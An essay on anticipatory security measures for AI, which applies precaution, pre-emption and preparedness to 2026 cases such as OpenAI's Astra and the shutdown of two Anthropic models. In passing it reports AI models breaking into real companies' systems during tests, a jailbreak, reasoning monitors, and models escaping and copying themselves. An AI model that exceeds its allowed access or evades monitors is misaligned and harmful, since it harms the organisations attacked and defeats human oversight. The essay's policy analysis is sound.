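# Anticipated future risks as grounds for present security measures on AI

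## How a future harm becomes a reason to act now

Anticipatory action is action taken now because of an event that may never happen. Governments, international bodies and companies now restrict, monitor or delay artificial intelligence (AI) systems because of what those systems, or the people using them, might do later.

On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out "critical" hacking ability in Astra, a model it was still developing. Under the company's safety rules, a model is Critical if it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended real-world systems and build working attacks on them without human help. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a goal. OpenAI tightened security around Astra, monitored its reasoning for risky actions, and paused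 any internal work on it that did not yet meet the new requirements. The company took these steps on the basis of a few days of internal test results and some experts' assessments, not in response to an attack by Astra.

In *Preemption, precaution, preparedness* (2010), the geographer Ben Anderson calls it seemingly paradoxical that a future becomes both "cause and justification" of something people do in the present. The cause and the justification are not equally hard to explain.

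An attack next year cannot cause a decision this August. OpenAI acted on things that already existed: test scores, expert opinions, and a set of rules, first published in December 2023, for what to do when such scores came in. Anderson calls this the "presence of the future". An event that has not happened can still be present as a number, a story, a report or a feeling of dread, and so affect what people do.

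A measure against a future harm is hard to justify because, if it works, the harm never happens and nobody can point to it afterwards. A quiet year after a restriction is equally consistent with the restriction having worked and with there having been no harm to prevent.

Further testing can reduce some of the uncertainty about a future harm. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), by 1 September Astra had found new flaws in a hardened browser and chained them into an attack that ran commands on the host computer. OpenAI concluded that the model met the Critical threshold. The tests settled what Astra could do, but still left open whether anyone would use it to cause serious damage, and how much.

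### Risk, uncertainty and ignorance

People can know much more about some future harms than others, and three terms describe the differences. Risk covers outcomes whose probabilities people can usefully estimate. Uncertainty covers outcomes that people can describe but whose probabilities they cannot usefully estimate. Ignorance covers outcomes that nobody has thought of. The economist Frank Knight made the distinction between risk and uncertainty famous in 1921.

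Some of the dangers in the Astra case are close to being risks, because their frequency can be estimated. OpenAI tested the model on a set of prompts designed to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, and Astra refused 91.5% of them, against 59% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. If real attackers write similar prompts, about 85 in every thousand will get through, but the estimate becomes less reliable the more their prompts differ from the test set. The possibility that a criminal group will use Astra to shut down a hospital network is an uncertainty. The outcome is easy to describe, but there is no past record from which to estimate how often it will happen.

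Ignorance is hard to illustrate because anything one can name in advance no longer counts as ignorance. Examples come only in hindsight, and even then people dispute them. In the summer of 2026, several AI companies disclosed that their models had broken into the systems of real organisations during security tests. Researchers had been writing for years about AI systems escaping from test environments, but the people who set up these tests evidently did not expect them to reach real companies. It seems best, then, to say whose ignorance one means.

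Anderson also distinguishes uncertain futures, which exceed what people know at present, from indeterminate ones, which can never be known perfectly. Three more weeks of testing reduced OpenAI's doubt about Astra's abilities, but no amount of testing the model will reveal what a still undecided attacker will choose to do. A measure based on uncertainty can reasonably include a review date, but one based on indeterminacy may have no natural end.

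### Two ways of being wrong

Anyone who decides whether to take a precaution before the facts are known can err by restricting something harmless (a false alarm) or by failing to restrict something harmful (a missed harm).

The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI #173*, describes what looks like a large false alarm. In June 2026 the White House imposed export controls that shut down two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Officials cited a "jailbreak", a way of getting a model to do what its safeguards forbid. By Mowshowitz's account, the jailbreak consisted of asking Fable to fix some code, and existing models easily found the same weaknesses that Fable did. Mowshowitz is a critic of the decision, and the officials complained that Anthropic had not taken the problem seriously enough. If he is right about the facts, the government shut down two models to block a capability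 that was already available. Smaller false alarms are routine. OpenAI warned that its checks on Astra would sometimes stop legitimate work, including work to defend computer systems.

The clearest missed harm of the same year involved GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had already rated High, one level below Critical. In July, it and an unreleased model took part in a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI learned of the hack a week after it happened. OpenAI later said that the safeguards on its public products would probably have prevented the attack, which suggests that these precautions were missing from the test where the harm arose.

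Missed harms can stay hidden until somebody looks for them, as two cases from 2026 show. According to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*, Google disclosed only in September, after an inquiry by the *Wall Street Journal*, that its Gemini model had hacked into three companies in May. Anthropic found three break-ins by its own models when staff went back over 141,000 test runs. These cases weaken the argument that missed harms come to light more readily than false alarms, though the argument has some merit. A missed harm leaves a victim, while a restriction imposed because of a false alarm often prevents the experiment that would have exposed the mistake.

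### What counts as a security measure

A security measure restricts who may build, hold, use or know about something, puts someone under surveillance, or prepares to use force. People impose such measures because they expect a serious threat. Many other precautions, such as car crash tests, have nothing to do with security.

The White House used export control, which keeps goods or knowledge from crossing a border, against Fable and Mythos. Licensing forbids an activity to anyone without permission. In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked for something close to licensing, with rules that would block the training or release of models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety (WPXI, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). Surveillance can target people, as terrorist watchlists do, or machines,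 as do the monitors that read Astra's reasoning while it works.

Secrecy in the AI industry is mostly about model weights, the long lists of numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who steals them can run the model without its maker's safeguards. Anthropic protects its weights with more than a hundred controls, including a limit on how fast data can leave its systems, which would make copying such a large file slow enough to notice. Restricted access means letting only some people use a system. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a model for finding and exploiting security flaws, in November 2026, only a small group of vetted customers got it. Mehraj, in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*, reported OpenAI's claim that its researchers had used the model to find 81 previously unknown, high-severity flaws in the Firefox browser. The drawback of the restriction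 is that defenders outside the group, who would also like to find such flaws, can't use the model. Finally, military preparation means forces, weapons and plans for using them, and in its most extreme form it is close to attack.

### Justified and legitimised

Any of these measures is justified if the reasons support it, and legitimised if the people whose consent or obedience it needs accept it. A measure can be one without the other. In 2002 the US Congress authorised war against Iraq, largely because of weapons that inspectors afterwards failed to find. The war was legitimised within American politics, but whether it was justified is a separate question. The missing weapons do not quite settle it, because a decision can be reasonable on the evidence available at the time and still turn out to be a false alarm, though many critics held that the evidence was also poor. Climate change is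 the opposite case. The reasons for acting have been strong for decades, yet Anderson points to a debate over whether apocalyptic pictures of a warmer world produce apathy instead of action.

Policy analysts and moral philosophers mostly ask whether a measure is justified, which depends on how likely the harm is, how bad it would be, and what burdens the measure would impose and on whom. Scholars in critical security studies, a branch of international relations, mostly ask how something came to count as a threat, who had the standing to declare it one, and what the declaration then allowed them to do. Each group tends to mistake the other's work for a bad answer to its own question. A threat that officials built up in speeches and reports may still be real, since true warnings also need somebody to write them down. And a sound argument for a restriction does not explain why one danger attracted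 restrictions while another, equally well supported, attracted none.

The two questions do overlap when the same body makes a decision and produces the evidence for it. Stockdale argues in E-IR's *Catastrophic Futures, Precarious Presents & Temporal Politics of (In)security* that this happens whenever a state acts against an attack it has only imagined. His example is the American no-fly list. In a 2015 federal court case, government officials said the list rested on "predictive" judgements about who might be dangerous, and an FBI official insisted that hunches were not enough. A former CIA analyst responded that he saw no sign that the government had ever checked whether its predictions were accurate. Outsiders who cannot inspect the reasons for a decision have little basis for judging it except their trust in the people who made it.

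OpenAI was in a similar position with Astra. It had written the threshold, run the tests, judged the results and decided on the release. But unlike a future hijacker, a model is available for others to test, and OpenAI said government agencies and selected safety organisations would also test Astra. How much that helps depends on what those testers are allowed to see and publish.

### From nuclear war to AI

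The practice of governing by imagined futures owes much to the Cold War. Planners could not estimate the chance or the course of a nuclear war from earlier ones, because there were none. Researchers at RAND, an American institute that advised the air force, instead wrote stories about possible wars, and Anderson credits them with first naming the scenario as a technique. The oil company Shell adopted it in the 1970s, and commercial consultants spread it further. Because a scenario does not need a probability, it was useful where none could be estimated, but it was also hard to refute.

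Environmental policy added the rule that a lack of full scientific certainty is no excuse for putting off protection. West German law adopted this rule from the 1970s, international agreements followed, and it became known as the precautionary principle. In 1987 governments agreed to cut the chemicals suspected of destroying the ozone layer while scientists were still establishing what had opened the hole over Antarctica. The period's best-known theory came from the German sociologist Ulrich Beck, who argued in *Risk Society* (1986) that industrial societies increasingly have to deal with dangers of their own making, such as radiation and pollution. These dangers spread across borders and generations, and insurers and regulators could not assess them with the calculations they had relied on.

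Anderson doubts that such dangers are incalculable, since institutions have responded to them by inventing new calculations. One firm, Risk Management Solutions, estimated losses from infectious disease by generating about 2,000 possible pandemics, each with its own virus, place of outbreak and countermeasures. Whether this turns uncertainty into risk, or only makes it look like risk, depends on how well the modelled pandemics match those that could occur. Modelling more pandemics would not help if they all shared the same error.

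After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States and its allies applied anticipatory thinking to people. In the E-IR essay, Stockdale lists measures including watchlists, frozen bank accounts, indefinite detention, the killing of suspects by drone, and the Bush Doctrine, under which the United States claimed the right to strike states before they attacked. On his reading, doubt about where the next attack would come from was the reason for these measures. He gives the example of Mohamed Hersi, a 25-year-old whom Canadian police arrested at Toronto airport in 2011, alleging that he was on his way to join the Somali militant group Al-Shabaab. The police conceded at the time that their investigation had not shown him to be a direct threat to Canada. A court gave him ten years, the maximum, for attempting to take part in terrorist activity. His lawyer called it close to a thought crime.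 Stockdale acknowledges that the law has long let police arrest people who are preparing a serious crime, so the case is less of a break with the past than it may appear.

The companies that build AI have also issued many of the warnings about it. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards against misuse for weapons of mass destruction. It said it had not determined whether the model required them but "could not rule out the need", nearly the wording OpenAI used about Astra fifteen months later. Anthropic added that it might remove or adjust the protections if further testing cleared the model. The break-ins of 2026 gave the industry actual incidents to point to, but anticipated harms remained a reason to act. At the end of November Anthropic delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. According to the account WPXI carried, Amodei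 said that no specific incident or concern lay behind the decision, and that he would extend the delay if he was not satisfied with progress on safety by January.

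## Precaution, prevention, pre-emption and preparedness

A company that delays its own training run and a government that invades another country can both claim to be acting before it is too late, but their actions have little else in common. The terms precaution, prevention, pre-emption and preparedness help to distinguish such measures.

Prevention means acting against a harm whose causes and likelihood are reasonably well known. Precaution means restraining an activity because it may cause serious harm, before anyone has established that it does. Pre-emption means acting against an actor or capability before the threat from it has formed. Preparedness means building the capacity to withstand an event and recover from it, without trying to stop it.

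| | Target | Timing | Knowledge needed | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prevention | A known cause of harm | Before the harm happens, or happens again | An established cause and a usable estimate of likelihood | Missed harm while people wait for proof |
| Precaution | An activity, whoever carries it out | After somebody has identified a possible harm, before it becomes irreversible | A credible reason to suspect serious harm | False alarm that stops something harmless or useful |
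| Pre-emption | A particular actor, or a capability it might gain | Before the threat has formed | A judgement of what the actor could do and would want to do | False alarm that also provokes the target |
| Preparedness | The effects of an event on people and services | Built in advance, used once the event begins | A rough idea of the damage, with no need for a probability | Preparing for the wrong event |

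Prevention and precaution differ mainly in how much people know, so the same measure can be precautionary at one date and preventive at a later one. In 1898 Lucy Deane, a British factory inspector, reported that asbestos dust was harming workers. A ban then, based on a few inspectors' observations, would have been precautionary. By the time Britain banned the last type of asbestos in 1999, researchers had known for decades that it caused cancer, so the ban was preventive. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* counts such delays among the main motives for precautionary rules. Regulators waited for proof that asbestos caused lung disease, and by then it was often too late to avoid severe harm.

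Pre-emption is aimed at an opponent who, unlike a hazard such as asbestos, can react to it. A government that expects an attack may arm faster or strike first, so a false alarm can help create the threat. International lawyers usually use "pre-emptive" only for a strike against an attack that is visibly about to happen, and call a strike against a more distant threat "preventive war". Scholars of anticipatory action use "pre-emption" in a broader sense that includes preventive war.

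Anderson treats precaution, pre-emption and preparedness as three "logics" of government and distinguishes them largely by when they start. Precaution begins once someone has identified a particular threat, and his examples include moratoriums on new technologies and cuts in greenhouse gases. Pre-emption begins earlier, before anyone has identified a particular threat. Preparedness takes effect after the event has begun. In Britain, fuel shortages and foot-and-mouth disease led to the Civil Contingencies Act of 2004. Preparedness there included rest centres for people who had lost their homes and anonymous industrial units with back-up communications for businesses, neither of which makes a flood or a bombing less likely.

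Of the four approaches, preparedness requires the least knowledge about the threat, but it still requires some. The Covid-19 Inquiry concluded in 2024 that the UK had prepared for the wrong pandemic, because its plans assumed influenza.

### The texts of the precautionary principle

The best-known version of the precautionary principle is Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992). It says that governments may not use "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason for postponing cost-effective measures to protect the environment where there are threats of "serious or irreversible damage".

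Principle 15 is much narrower than "better safe than sorry". It rules out only one reason for delay, the lack of full scientific certainty. A government could still postpone a measure because it cost too much or because the evidence suggested that there was no danger. The principle also does not specify which measure to choose or how much evidence should trigger it.

The European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000) filled some of these gaps. It covered human, animal and plant health as well as the environment, and appeared a few years after the crisis over BSE, or mad cow disease, had damaged public trust in food regulators. Officials may invoke the principle once they have identified possible harmful effects and a scientific evaluation has left the risk uncertain. They can then, as EUR-Lex's *The precautionary principle* puts it in summary,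 stop the distribution of a product or order it off the market. The Commission attached six conditions to any such measure:

- Proportionality: the measure fits the level of protection that the authorities have chosen, and does not aim at zero risk.
- Non-discrimination: comparable situations get the same treatment.
- Consistency: the measure resembles those already in force in similar areas where the evidence is complete.
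- Costs and benefits: officials compare what would follow from acting with what would follow from not acting.
- Review: the measure stays provisional, and officials revisit it when new data arrive.
- Responsibility for evidence: officials can assign somebody the job of producing the missing research.

The review condition allows a precaution to end, at least on paper. The non-discrimination condition had a more commercial purpose. Europe's trading partners suspected it of using health worries to keep out their goods, and the European Commission presented the guidelines in a press release as a guard against disguised protectionism.

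The conditions are also useful for judging measures taken outside Europe. They did not bind the White House when it shut down Fable and Mythos, but if Mowshowitz is right that existing models had the same capability, the shutdown would have failed the non-discrimination test even if that capability was dangerous.

### Harm, knowledge and remedy

The philosopher Daniel Steel divides any precautionary principle into a harm condition, a knowledge condition and a recommended precaution, which he calls a tripod. Under such a principle, people should take the precaution if a threat meets the harm condition and what they know about it meets the knowledge condition. The economist Alan Randall gives the same structure as a formula with three blanks: when the evidence is stronger than *E* and the threat is more serious than *T*, the precaution should be more potent than *R*. The Internet Encyclopedia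 of Philosophy describes both versions.

OpenAI's handling of Astra in August 2026 fits the form. The harm condition was hacking ability at the Critical level, the knowledge condition was that OpenAI could not rule out that the model had this ability, and the remedy was its new restrictions on work with the model.

Changing any one part would have produced a very different rule. If the harm condition had been "any help to a cybercriminal", the rule would have covered most models that can write code. If the knowledge condition had been "tests have shown the ability", OpenAI could have waited another 25 days, until its findings of 1 September. The remedy could have been as weak as logging the model's actions or as strong as deleting the model.

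Versions of the precautionary principle range from very weak to very strong, as the OECD notes. The Rio Declaration's version is on the weak side. It applies only to serious or irreversible threats, and it says only that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. Around 35 scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists produced a stronger version at a 1998 meeting at Wingspread, in Wisconsin. It covers any threat of harm to health or the environment, says that people should take precautionary measures, and places the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity.

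A developer who bears the burden of proof must show that a product is safe to some agreed standard, not with absolute certainty, and most of the argument is then about the standard. The burden also gives the developer a reason to study the product. If the product counted as safe until somebody proved otherwise, the developer might prefer not to look.

The most demanding version in the Encyclopedia's survey is the philosopher Martin Peterson's rule, which excludes any option with a non-zero probability of an outcome worse than some fixed threshold. This leaves almost no knowledge condition. The rule is difficult to apply to AI because training a powerful model and pausing might both lead to catastrophe, so it excludes both. A pause might do so, for instance, by letting a less careful rival get ahead.

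Steel answers by requiring consistency, so a version of the precautionary principle may not recommend against the precautions it calls for. He would specify the harm that people want to avoid, then choose the least demanding knowledge condition under which the principle stops forbidding its own precautions. He would then take the cheapest of the remaining precautions.

Randall adds that the more a remedy is likely to reveal about the threat, the less evidence people should need before trying it. This seems a fair defence of OpenAI's low threshold in August, because the company kept testing Astra under the tighter controls and had an answer within weeks. The same principle would poorly support a permanent ban on training, because the ban would stop people from learning whether it was necessary.

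### From insurance to counter-terrorism

In *The return of Descartes's malicious demon*, the French philosopher François Ewald (2002) placed precaution at the end of a longer history of how societies deal with misfortune. For much of the nineteenth century, an injured worker who wanted compensation had to show that the employer was at fault. Ewald calls the outlook behind such rules "responsibility". Under the next outlook, "solidarity", people accepted that factories would injure a certain number of workers each year, and insurance paid the victims without proof of fault.

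Both arrangements depend on compensation, and insurers need to know roughly how often accidents happen. In Ewald's account, precaution is for cases where scientists cannot settle how likely the harm is and no payment could make up for it. The demon of his title comes from Descartes, who imagined a being powerful enough to deceive him about everything and so refused to rely on any belief he could doubt. Ewald's precautionary official similarly imagines the worst that an apparently innocent new product might hide. The official still consults science, but "less for the knowledge it offers than for the doubt it insinuates". OpenAI's phrase "cannot rule out" is an example of expert doubt prompting a measure.

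In a later interview with Politique Internationale, *The worry of uncertainty*, Ewald described a conflict between two camps. One believes that the available data can make every risk calculable. The other believes that human knowledge is fundamentally limited and that decisions must allow for what nobody yet knows.

In *Governing terrorism through risk* (2007), the international relations scholars Aradau and van Munster applied Ewald's account to the war on terror. They argued that four linked ideas had come to guide governments, and each has a role in the tripod. The first, the prospect of serious and irreversible damage, supplies the harm condition. The second, the worst-case scenario, replaces a knowledge condition, since a coherent story of catastrophe is enough. The third, zero risk, governs the remedy, which has no natural stopping point if any remaining danger is unacceptable. The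 fourth is a shift in the burden of proof, so that the suspect loses when evidence is missing.

Aradau and van Munster take most of their examples from Britain. After the September 2001 attacks, the government held foreign terrorism suspects in London's Belmarsh prison without trial or a fixed end date. They cite a newspaper report that the evidence against suspects there included a pair of boots donated to Chechen rebels, and write that the prisoners had to show they were harmless. Surveillance widened for a related reason. An official account of the London bombings of 7 July 2005 found the four bombers unexceptional, and if no profile can pick out a bomber, the police have a reason to watch everybody. Two weeks after those bombings, police officers mistook Jean Charles de Menezes, an electrician with no connection to terrorism, for a suicide bomber and shot him dead on an Underground train.

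The four ideas describe these cases well, but counter-terrorism as a whole less well. No government really pursued zero risk, which would have meant closing the Underground. Older methods also survived, as Aradau and van Munster stress. For example, after insurers told the US Congress that terrorism had become uninsurable, Congress passed an act in 2002 under which the federal government would temporarily share the losses while a private market recovered.

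This kind of precaution also differs greatly from the European Commission's, because counter-terrorism officials borrowed the part of the principle that allows action under uncertainty and left out the limits on that action. The Commission had ruled out zero risk as a goal and asked for proportionate measures that treated like cases alike. In December 2004 Britain's highest court ruled against the Belmarsh detentions on very similar grounds. The judges found them disproportionate, and discriminatory because British suspects who posed the same danger remained free.

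Aradau and van Munster also count the invasion of Iraq as precaution, while Anderson counts it as pre-emption. *Precaution, Preemption* (de Goede and Randalls, 2009) compares terrorism with climate change and concludes that precaution and pre-emption share a history and are "not easily separable". Their reasoning is hard to separate, since both involve acting on a serious but unproven danger, but the measures are easier to separate. Identical arguments can support restricting a chemical and detaining a man for what he might do, but the man, unlike the chemical, has rights and may turn out to have been innocent.

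### Pre-emption and the Iraq war

In its National Security Strategy of September 2002, the United States announced that it would act against "emerging threats before they are fully formed". International lawyers had traditionally asked for signs of an imminent attack, such as armies gathering at a border. The United States argued that terrorists and hostile states would give no such sign, and that the greater the threat, the stronger the case for acting while the time and place of an attack were still uncertain. This reasoning has nearly the same structure as Principle 15, since both hold that uncertainty about a serious threat is no reason to wait.

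The United States and its allies invaded Iraq in March 2003 after telling their publics that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was trying to build nuclear ones. The Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched for the weapons after the invasion, reported in 2004 that it had found no stockpiles. It judged that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme and destroyed its chemical stocks in 1991, but that Saddam Hussein had wanted to be able to restart weapons programmes once international sanctions ended.

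That last finding makes it hard to judge pre-emption in Iraq by its results. A defender can argue that the intention was there, and that a war meant to stop threats before they form should be expected to find no finished weapons. But governments had asked for support on the claim that the weapons existed, and by that claim the war was a false alarm. Moreover, if finding weapons would have vindicated the invasion and finding none does not count against it, no search could have shown that it was a mistake.

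Tony Blair, the British prime minister, gave a better argument in a speech of March 2004 that Aradau and van Munster quote at length. He said that intelligence is not hard fact and that a leader has to make a judgement. "Would you prefer us to act, even if it turns out to be wrong?" he asked. The alternative, he said, was to do nothing and hope. Blair was right that either choice could be a mistake and that somebody had to choose, but he left out the option of continuing inspections. United Nations inspectors had been back in Iraq since November 2002, had found no stockpiles, and were asking for a few more months. Continued inspection would have kept pressure on Iraq while reducing the uncertainty, which is the kind of remedy Randall favours.

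War itself also does serious and irreversible harm. Well over 100,000 Iraqi civilians died violently in the years after the 2003 invasion, and the organisation that later became Islamic State grew out of the insurgency against the occupation. Anderson argues that under a pre-emptive logic such effects are neither failures nor successes, because inaction was never an option and every new danger is also an opportunity for further action. This may describe how some officials thought, but others can still judge the war by comparing its aims with its effects.

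### Where measures on AI belong

A pause in training is usually a precaution. Anthropic's delay restrains an activity, and the company imposed it on itself. The company acted on very little knowledge of the risk, since by Amodei's account nothing specific had prompted the delay, but the measure was correspondingly mild. A pause would no longer be a precaution if a government forced it on one foreign rival and let its own companies continue, because it would then target an actor. If a company spends the pause rehearsing how to shut down a model that has escaped its controls, the pause is partly preparedness.

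Export controls on advanced chips are harder to classify. The United States has restricted their sale to China since 2022, and the category depends on how officials defend the policy. It is prevention if they point to particular military projects that already use such chips, precaution if they say that very large AI models may be dangerous whoever builds them, and pre-emption if they want to keep a rival from gaining an advantage it does not yet have.

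The Commission's non-discrimination condition helps distinguish precaution from pre-emption. American companies can buy the same chips and train the same kinds of model, so concern about the models themselves cannot explain the whole policy. Good evidence that large models are safe would be a reason to lift a precaution but not a pre-emptive control, because the government imposing that control fears a rival having a powerful model even if the model is safe. An official who defends the policy as a precaution but keeps it for pre-emptive reasons will therefore never find the evidence sufficient.

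Some people urge governments to stockpile vaccines, drugs and protective equipment in case AI helps somebody to make a new disease. This is preparedness. Stockpiles do not prevent anyone from building the pathogen, though a well-known stockpile might discourage an attacker who expects the attack to fail. They would be just as useful against a natural outbreak, so there is a case for them even if the fear about AI proves unfounded. The research behind a stockpile can belong to a different category. Anderson classes the creation of new viruses for disease control as pre-emption, because scientists create a danger in order to get ahead of it. A government that thinks of its whole programme as preparedness may pay too little attention to laboratory safety.

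The most dangerous case is the threat to sabotage a rival's data centres. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and technology executive Alexandr Wang expect that major powers may soon deter one another through what they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). If a state saw a rival making a bid for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly everything, it could disable the project, first by covert means such as cyberattacks and in the extreme case by bombing data centres. Since every state would know this, none would make such a bid.

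Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang deny that they advocate attacks. They compare themselves to the Cold War analysts who described mutual assured destruction without wanting a nuclear war, and contrast MAIM with proposals for one group to destroy the world's AI chips on its own initiative. The denial is fair but incomplete, because they also suggest ways to build a stable regime on these threats, and a threat deters a rival only if the rival believes someone will carry it out.

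Anderson lists deterrence separately from his three main logics, and MAIM is deterrence as long as it works. If it fails and a state carries out the sabotage, the sabotage is pre-emption. The comparison with nuclear weapons then becomes misleading, because nuclear retaliation follows an attack, whereas a state would sabotage an AI project before the project had harmed anyone. The state would have to judge from outside what its rival was building, how close the rival was to finishing and what it meant to do with the result. American and British intelligence agencies got comparable questions about Iraq wrong.

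*Against racing to AGI* (2025), a paper on the rivalry to build artificial general intelligence, argues that deterrence through mutual threats would slow both sides, though probably not stop them permanently. It holds that deterrence deserves most consideration if there is substantive evidence that a catastrophe or a decisive advantage for one side is imminent. That condition would restore something like the traditional legal requirement of imminence. The paper also warns of military escalation and notes that if AI projects become very hard to sabotage, only the threat of missiles would remain. Companies already have good reasons to make their projects harder to sabotage and are doing so, since many of the controls that protect a model's weights from theft also make covert sabotage more difficult.

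The choice of label has legal consequences too. A regulator who restrains a company as a precaution acts under domestic law, and the company can usually challenge the decision in court. The United Nations Charter allows a state to use force in self-defence if an armed attack occurs, and training a model is not an armed attack. If one state bombed another's data centre to stop the training, the state that was bombed would have a fairly strong claim to have suffered an armed attack.

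## The case for acting before a catastrophe is shown to be likely

Most arguments for restricting AI ahead of any catastrophe share five premises:

- The harm could be catastrophic.
- The harm could be irreversible.
- Its probability is not negligible.
- A measure taken now would reduce the risk.
- The measure costs much less than the harm would.

People who accept these premises usually conclude that somebody should take the measure now, even if the catastrophe will probably never happen. Homeowners reason in much the same way when they insure against fire, though their insurers can use long records of past fires to set premiums.

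The premises alone do not quite establish the conclusion. A measure that costs a thousandth as much as the harm can still be a waste of money if the harm is very unlikely or the measure barely affects it. Deciding whether to act also requires a rule for weighing possible outcomes, and the rules that economists and philosophers have proposed sometimes lead to different decisions.

### Expected value

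The standard rule is to multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability, add up the results for each option, and choose the option with the highest total, which economists call its expected value. For a precaution, this means acting if

probability of the harm × share of the risk removed × size of the harm > cost of the measure.

In a hypothetical case, a catastrophe would cost $10 trillion, and a $10 billion measure would remove a fifth of the risk. The measure breaks even if the probability of catastrophe is 0.5%, because 0.5% of a fifth of $10 trillion is $10 billion. At a probability of 1%, it prevents $20 billion of expected harm, for a net gain of $10 billion, so it is worth paying for even though there is a 99% chance that the catastrophe would never have happened.

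Now suppose the measure also raises the chance of another, equally large harm by 0.2 percentage points. That adds an expected loss of $20 billion, which turns the net gain of $10 billion into a net loss of $10 billion. The increase offsets the 0.2-point reduction in the first risk, so the money spent on the measure achieves no overall reduction in risk. It is hard to believe that anyone can estimate the side effects of an AI policy to within 0.2 percentage points, so a calculation like this one can easily have the wrong sign.

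People who cannot estimate the probability can still use the break-even figure, since they only have to judge whether the probability is above 0.5%. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, recommends this kind of analysis when officials know the range of possible outcomes but not their probabilities. If a cybersecurity rule costs $100 million and its benefits lie somewhere between $150 million and $5 billion, officials should adopt it, because even the lowest benefit exceeds the cost. Officials cannot use this method to decide when the costs and benefits of a technology could each be anything from nothing to $900 billion or more, which may well be the case for advanced AI.

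### Objections to the premises

People have often predicted catastrophe from new technologies and have usually been wrong. Sunstein points out that philosophers who wanted regulators to concentrate on the worst case used genetically modified crops and nuclear power as their examples, and that both now look "badly out of date". This record is a good reason to discount the next warning somewhat, but we can infer little from it about how bad an AI disaster could be, and people have also underestimated dangers, such as asbestos. Sunstein also quotes the economist John Maynard Keynes, who wrote that one way people cope with an unknowable future is to ignore the prospect of changes they know nothing about. Somebody who argues that AI will be harmless because earlier inventions mostly were is doing this.

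Precautions can be irreversible as well. *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in an OECD manual on cost-benefit analysis, makes this point about climate policy, where nobody can recover the money spent on cutting emissions or undo the warming caused by waiting. Deaths that occur because a restriction delays a new drug are also irreversible. Still, people can usually resume an activity they have postponed, which they could not do after extinction. How far this favours restricting AI depends on the step in question. A company can withdraw a model that runs on its own computers, as the shutdown of Fable and Mythos showed. But nobody can withdraw a model once its weights are public, because anyone may have copied them. The same would be true of a model that had escaped and was copying itself.

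The premise about probability attracts the most criticism, because nobody knows what the probability is. Sunstein doubts that anyone has a basis for saying whether the chance that AI will produce horrific harm within 50 years is 10%, 20%, 40% or 60%. Some economists, including Milton Friedman, denied that this is a problem, arguing that people's choices reveal the probabilities they assign to events. Sunstein replies that one could infer probabilities in the same way from his two Labradors' choices about cars and strangers, but that this does not mean the dogs know the odds. The same doubt applies to AI experts' estimates.

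Leaving an unknown probability out of the calculation has the same effect as setting it to zero, so it is no more neutral. Farber (2022), in *Catastrophic Uncertainty and Regulatory Impact Analysis*, warns that ignoring catastrophes whose likelihood nobody can quantify could seriously skew the analysis, and gives runaway AI as an example. In the invented case, a critic of the measure has to believe that the probability is below one in 200, or 0.5%. Many critics who rightly say that nobody can justify a figure of 20% would find it just as hard to justify one below 0.5%. Supporters have to justify a figure above 0.5%. If neither side can justify its figure, the standard of proof determines which side should lose.

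Ignorance may strengthen the case for acting. *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space* (2026) quotes the economists Grant and Quiggin, who compare a well-understood option with one whose consequences depend largely on unknown unknowns. If most surprises are unpleasant, an analysis of only the known risks will overrate the less familiar option. Whether most surprises are unpleasant matters a great deal for AI, which could also produce pleasant ones, such as a treatment nobody was looking for.

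Slowing down AI development may not reduce the risk. The economist Li Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, separates two sources of danger. Step hazard comes from training a stronger model whose properties nobody yet knows, and it depends on how far developers advance, not how long they take. State hazard comes from having a model of a given strength in use, and it builds up each month. Slower progress towards the same end point therefore leaves the step hazard unchanged and adds months of state hazard. A slowdown makes people safer only if somebody uses the time to make the later models less dangerous, and Gan notes that nobody has measured how much protection a month of safety research provides.

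Sunstein warns that eliminating the worst cases from AI would also eliminate extraordinary gains in wealth, health and safety. Supporters of precaution can answer that this is an objection to a ban, and that testing models or guarding their weights has far smaller downsides. But they then have to claim both the benefits and the small downsides for the same measure. Requiring companies to report large training runs has few downsides but may do little to reduce the risk. A ten-year halt to training might reduce it a lot, but we would lose whatever AI would have contributed to medicine and other fields in that time. The argument fails if somebody has the halt in mind when claiming that the measure works and the reporting rule in mind when claiming that it has few downsides, and this is probably the easiest mistake to make without anyone noticing.

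### Maximin and its conditions

Some people who think the probabilities are unknowable prefer maximin, a rule that doesn't require them. Someone following maximin chooses the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad. In *A core precautionary principle* (2006), the philosopher Stephen Gardiner describes a choice between option A, which leads to either winning $100 or being shot, and option B, which leads to either winning $50 or getting a slap on the wrist. Under maximin, the choice is B, and most people with no idea of the odds would agree.

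In other cases the rule is far too cautious. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares an option that yields either 7 or 6 with one that yields either 15 or 5. Maximin selects the former, which gives up a possible gain of 8 to avoid a possible loss of 1. Gardiner therefore limits the rule to situations that meet four conditions, three of which he takes from the political philosopher John Rawls:

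- People cannot estimate the likelihoods of the outcomes, or can do so only very insecurely.
- They care relatively little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
- The options that maximin rejects have unacceptable outcomes.
- The outcomes under consideration are realistic.

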